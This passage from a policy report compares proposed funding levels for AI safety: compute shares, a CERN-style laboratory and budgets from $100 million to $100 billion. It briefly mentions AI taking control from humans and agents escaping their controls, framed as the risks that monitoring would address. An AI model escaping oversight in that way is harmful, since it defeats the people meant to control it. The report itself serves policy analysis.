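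Hinton repeated the figure in 2025 but applied it to computing power, saying that companies should give safety research "like a third" of their computing (CBS News, *"Godfather of AI" Geoffrey Hinton warns AI could take control from humans*). If he meant all their computing, this is a much higher target than a third of research budgets, because companies also use a great deal of computing to serve customers. CBS asked the AI companies Hinton had mentioned what share they actually gave, and none provided a number.

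Bengio now puts more emphasis on legal controls and on building an alternative outside the companies. In an essay for the news site Transformer, Bengio (2026) urged people who prioritise safety to leave the leading AI companies, and wrote that LawZero had a plan to secure "billions more" beyond the money from Canada and Germany. Bengio also wrote that no level of catastrophic risk is acceptable. No budget target can guarantee that standard is met, since even very generous funding could leave some risk.

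Others compare AI with nuclear power. In *专访张宏江：全球对AI安全科研的经费投入远远不够* (程, 2026), Zhang Hongjiang, founding chairman of the Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence, said that funding for AI safety research is far too low. He recalled a Berkeley professor asking a meeting of AI experts what share of research money for nuclear power stations goes to safety. The interviewer guessed 95 percent, but a journalist's guess is no basis for a target. Zhang also said that AI is harder to control than nuclear technology, because software leaves fewer physical traces and many competing companies develop AI.

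### Shares of computing power

Newer proposals tend to specify shares of computing, which auditors can measure more easily than whether a salary pays for safety work. In the summer of 2026 the AI Futures Project proposed that the US government require companies to use a minimum share of their computing for safety research, starting at about 5 percent and rising to about 25 percent. At least 70 percent would go to outside customers, so once the safety share reached 25 percent, no more than 5 percent would be left for making models more capable.

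Companies would have to publish the results of the safety research and most of the code, to avoid arguments about what counts as safety. If a company used the reserved computing to improve its products, it would pay for all of it while its competitors shared the benefit. But companies might also keep their best methods out of the experiments to prevent leaks, which would make the research less relevant to their most advanced models. The AI Futures Project would therefore start at 5 percent, low enough that little harm would follow if companies used all of it for capabilities, and raise the share only if the rule worked. Companies could also donate the computing to outside safety groups.

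At the higher level, safety would receive at least five times as much computing as capability research. Anthropic's 6 percent, by contrast, is a share of research computing only. The proposal is mainly for a period when AI can already automate software engineering, and one of its purposes is to slow AI progress, so 25 percent is not an estimate of how much computing safety researchers could use well today.

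Most of the computing for this proposal would come from capability research. In Gan's model, a company gives up less by taking computing from research than from customers if customers would receive less than about 63.5 percent of its computing after the period of rapid development. Above that share, taking it from customers is the better option. The threshold changes with the model's assumptions, so it can't determine which source a real company should use.

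IFP, a US think tank, proposes shifting resources only if there is evidence of danger. Experts would first identify which kinds of automated AI research pose severe risks and set thresholds for them. A company that passed a threshold would have incentives to move staff and computing power towards safer methods, protection for society or wider use of existing AI. This would cost less than a fixed share if AI turned out to be safe, but it requires someone to measure the risk reliably and in time.

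### CERN, Apollo and the Manhattan Project

Some proposals base the funding level on a well-known project instead of a percentage. CERN, the European particle physics laboratory, is an attractive model because many countries share its costs and publish its results. Its members pay roughly 1.2 billion Swiss francs a year. A similar AI laboratory would probably cost much more, because it would have to keep replacing its chips. In 2024 a Brussels think tank now called the Centre for Future Generations put the cost of a European "CERN for AI" at €30 billion to €35 billion over its first three years. The laboratory would develop AI as well as make it safer, so only part of that sum would be safety spending.

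People have used the Manhattan Project to argue for opposite goals. In 2023 the economist Samuel Hammond proposed a Manhattan Project for AI safety. A year later a US congressional commission on China recommended a programme like the Manhattan Project to build AI as capable as people. Almost all of that programme's spending would go to capabilities.

*Safety Features for a Centralized AGI Project* (2025) considers how to reduce the danger if the US government took control of building AGI. The project would keep checking whether it was on course to control AI more intelligent than people, and would stay able to change direction if it wasn't. These safeguards could matter more than the size of the budget, because the project would itself create the risk it was trying to control.

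A call for "an Apollo programme for AI safety" also does not specify how much to spend, since matching Apollo's peak year could mean spending $25 billion or $120 billion today.

### What four levels of funding could buy

The funding levels in the table below are illustrative, not forecasts or recommended budgets. Each level is ten times the one before. The last column divides the full amount at each level by $600,000, roughly what governments and donors spent per person in the field in 2025.

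| Money per year | What it could buy | Closest existing programme | People |
|---|---|---|---|
| $100 million | One national institute that tests major models, with a small grant programme | AISI, about $81 million | 170 |
| $1 billion | A licensing regulator with its own inspectors and research | NRC, $972 million | 1,700 |
| $10 billion | Several regulators and laboratories, large public computers and constant monitoring | Between the whole FDA, $7.1 billion, and FAA operations, about $13.7 billion | 17,000 |
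| $100 billion | A government project to build advanced AI under strict controls | Twice the US Department of Energy, $49.1 billion | 170,000 |

Britain's funding is already close to $100 million, and Obernolte's withdrawn amendment would have brought CAISI to the same level. An institute of this size can test the most important models and pay for some outside research, but it can't regularly inspect every developer or check most of the evidence that a licensing law would produce.

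With $1 billion, a regulator could station inspectors inside every large AI company, as the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) does at nuclear power plants. It could also pay for research on better tests. Fees could cover most of the cost once developers needed licences. The NRC spends about $350,000 per staff member, and at that rate $1 billion would support about 2,900 people, twice as many as now work in all of AI safety. A government would need several years to train them, so it would make sense to pass the law and begin recruiting well before the budget reached this level.

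A budget of $10 billion would resemble those of agencies that help run a system every day. The White House requested almost $14.2 billion for FAA operations in fiscal 2027, according to AAAE's *Airport Alert*. Much of this money pays for controllers who direct aircraft in real time. The nearest AI equivalent would be a public service that monitored powerful AI agents around the clock and stopped those that escaped their controls. Most of the money would have to go to computing, because the field couldn't supply 17,000 qualified people for many years. Spending this much would be wasteful unless AI agents were common and dangerous enough to need such a service.

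At $100 billion, the programme would cost about twice the US Department of Energy's entire budget for fiscal 2026, which DOE's *Budget in Brief* puts at $49.1 billion. More than two-thirds of that budget is for defence, mainly nuclear weapons. Safety research alone could not plausibly use $100 billion a year at present. A government could spend that much only by buying chips, power stations and data centres on the scale of the largest technology companies, at which point it would be building advanced AI itself. Most of the money would therefore count as capabilities spending, even if safety were the reason for the project.
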